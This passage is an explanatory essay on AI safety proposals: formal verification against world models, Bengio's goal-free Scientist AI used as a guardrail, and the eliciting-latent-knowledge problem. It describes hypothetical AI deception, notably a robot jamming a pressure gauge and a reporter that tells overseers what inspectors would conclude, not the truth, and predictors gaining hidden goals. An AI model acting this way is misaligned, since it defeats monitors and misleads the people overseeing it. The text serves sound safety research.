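A mathematical proof about software usually assumes a known machine. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers proved correct against a formal specification. It contrasts such software with AI systems, particularly robots, that operate in environments their designers only partly know. A proof that such a system is safe cannot cover hazards missing from the model of its environment.

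Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. In the earlier medical example, models M and N fit the same training data but give different predictions for patients who take a second drug. A verifier that uses both models can guarantee only that treatment 1 will cure at least 40% of those patients and treatment 0 at least 20%. If the specification requires 50%, the verifier certifies neither treatment, which is the right result on that evidence. But using several models helps only if one of them is close enough to the truth.

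Modelling human behaviour requires even more caution. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and checking the system against all of it, without assigning probabilities. A longer list is safer but makes the certificate harder to obtain. For example, if a driving model allows any pedestrian to leap into the road at any moment, hardly any car could be certified to drive at a useful speed.

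Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an agent needs a model that is accurate along the path it plans to take, whereas a verifier needs one that covers everything the agent might do. The agent's model may also be in a form that nobody can read or check.

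Their final reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage over a test report that leaves its assumptions unstated, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

One ambitious way to handle the world's complexity is to derive models from the laws of physics and prove that each simplification is sound. But even a perfect account of physics would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be derived from physical laws alone. Someone has to measure those facts, and the measurements will not cover everything.

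The calculation may also be impractical. Formal verification takes a lot of expert work even for fairly simple programs, and davidad expects the score for a whole policy to be extremely hard to compute. He hopes to combine exact checking algorithms with AI systems that suggest where to look, so that a bad suggestion would waste time but not produce a false proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that AI will automate most of the search for proofs, since a program short enough for people to inspect can check a finished proof.

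They also expect a world model to be simpler than a good policy in many domains. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down a short rule for playing well. A simpler model is easier to inspect, but the verifier still has to work out what a complicated policy does under the model's rules.

Shorter plans reduce the effect of model errors. With an error of one in 10,000 per step, a robot permitted to take only 50 steps has at most a 0.5% chance of meeting a situation that the model gets wrong. But twenty such permissions in a row raise that limit back to 9.5%, unless the checks between them catch some of the errors. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the model's predictions during use and switching to a simpler backup system when those predictions fail. A backup is necessary because just switching the system off can be dangerous, as it would be for a car's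 controller in traffic.

Some narrower uses avoid most of these difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Such guarantees could be useful even if nobody ever verifies a general-purpose agent.

### A predictor without goals

A verifier needs reliable forecasts, and an AI system that pursues a particular outcome may have a reason to distort them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its two main parts are a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, a second network that uses those theories to answer questions.

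The answers average over all plausible theories, weighted by how well each fits the data and how simple it is. Suppose a theory with a weight of 90% predicts that an action is harmless, and another with a weight of 10% predicts a 50% chance of harm. The averaged answer is a 5% chance of harm. A network that used only the first theory would put the chance at zero. Bengio and colleagues also expect averaging to reduce model exploitation, in which a planner pursues what they call "false treasures".

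Averaging is less strict than checking the worst case. If M and N are equally likely, treatment 1 has an expected cure rate of 60% for patients who take the second drug, so it would meet a 50% requirement on average, but a worst-case verifier would not certify it. Averaging is reasonable when the weights are reliable. If the weights depend mostly on a preference for simple theories, checking the worst case may be better, although it will block more actions that would have been useful.

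One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI agents propose. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, and separate software would compare the forecasts with fixed safety limits before allowing the patch. The decision would depend only on the action's predicted effects, whatever the agent's goal.

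A capable predictor might acquire goals during training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies on two safeguards against this. The first is to label the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor has to explain why people write what they do instead of learning to imitate their writing. The second, consequence invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. For example, developers may not choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing the events their forecasts led to.

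Predictions can still affect the world under this rule. In the earlier hospital example, a forecast of either 80% or 20% for the same patient would prove correct, because the forecast determines the treatment. The choice between these outcomes remains, and Bengio and colleagues would leave it to separate software with explicit criteria that people can audit, so that it is not hidden inside the predictor.

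They also derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would carry too high a risk of serious harm even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

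The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful scheme has to pass 30 safety checks, and a random predictor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it at each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of the scheme passing every check is 10^−30. But if all 30 checks depend on one fact, a single mistake about that fact could let the scheme through, and the chance would be close to 10%. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms that a single mistake could cause, so the result depends on how often real dangers require many coordinated mistakes. The theorem also doesn't give values for C and R, so developers would have to estimate them for a particular design.

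The guarantee is also limited because the theorem compares the predictor with the best conclusions that the data and the starting assumptions support, not with reality. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. If the data fit both M and N, a perfectly honest predictor will be unsure about the second drug, and it may underestimate a danger that barely appears in its data.

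### When the sensors look fine

All these proposals require people to find out what a model represents. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a central obstacle to doing this, which they named eliciting latent knowledge. A model may represent a fact that its developers cannot see for themselves, and the developers need a way to make the model report it.

Suppose a plant's model predicts the readings of a pressure gauge. A robot plans to jam the gauge, which will then show normal pressure while the pipe leaks. The model has to represent the leak and the jammed gauge to predict later readings correctly, but the readings it predicts look normal. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer the question "Is the pipe intact?". They train it on past cases where inspectors have answered that question.

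At least two reporters could do well in this training. One translates what the model represents about the pipe. The other uses the same internal information to work out what an inspector would conclude from the gauge. The two give the same answer whenever the inspectors are right. When the robot jams the gauge, the first reports a leak and the second reports that the pipe is intact.

Mistakes in the training answers would favour the reporter that predicts inspectors over the truthful one. If inspectors were wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, the truthful reporter would match 99% of their answers and the other would match all of them. Better inspections would remove that advantage, but the two reporters would still tie. The developers could separate them with cases where the gauge misleads inspectors and someone has dug up the pipe to check. That works only for deceptions that people can uncover,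 and a more capable agent might find ones they can't.

The same ambiguity affects the other proposals. Hibbard's agent is safe from the delusion box only if its utility depends on the pipe rather than the gauge. A verifier that works with a learned model needs a specification that refers to actual leaks. Davidad thinks research on latent knowledge should be used for this purpose, rather than to check whether an agent is planning to deceive anyone. He would apply it to a model that only predicts, so that people can define good and bad outcomes in the model's own terms.

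Scientist AI partly addresses this by treating "an inspector said the pipe is intact" and "the pipe is intact" as different statements, so a user can ask about the second directly. Whenever the data contain a claim, the system must consider that someone may have made it because it is true. The system must also give probabilities for the statements in its explanations, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another.

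This helps if the phrase "is intact" comes to refer to the pipe. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact about the world can explain many people's claims and measurements, but they treat this as an assumption to be tested. Where inspectors nearly always agree, "what inspectors would conclude" might explain the data almost as well. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem, since a network may also contain information it cannot put into words. They argue that their safety result does not need a full solution, because a predictor that used such information to cause serious harm would still have to make many coordinated errors.

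### Where the work stands in 2026

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI. In July 2026, it presented the new safety argument in its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents.

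Much of the system has not been built yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the main components at scale.

The guardrail is probably the easiest part to test against existing methods. Evaluators could give it records of agents' proposed actions, seal its forecasts and compare them with what happened. A good result would show that it can predict the kinds of harm in those records. To test whether it would also catch an agent that jams the gauge, they would need cases where they know about the leak but the sensors show nothing wrong.
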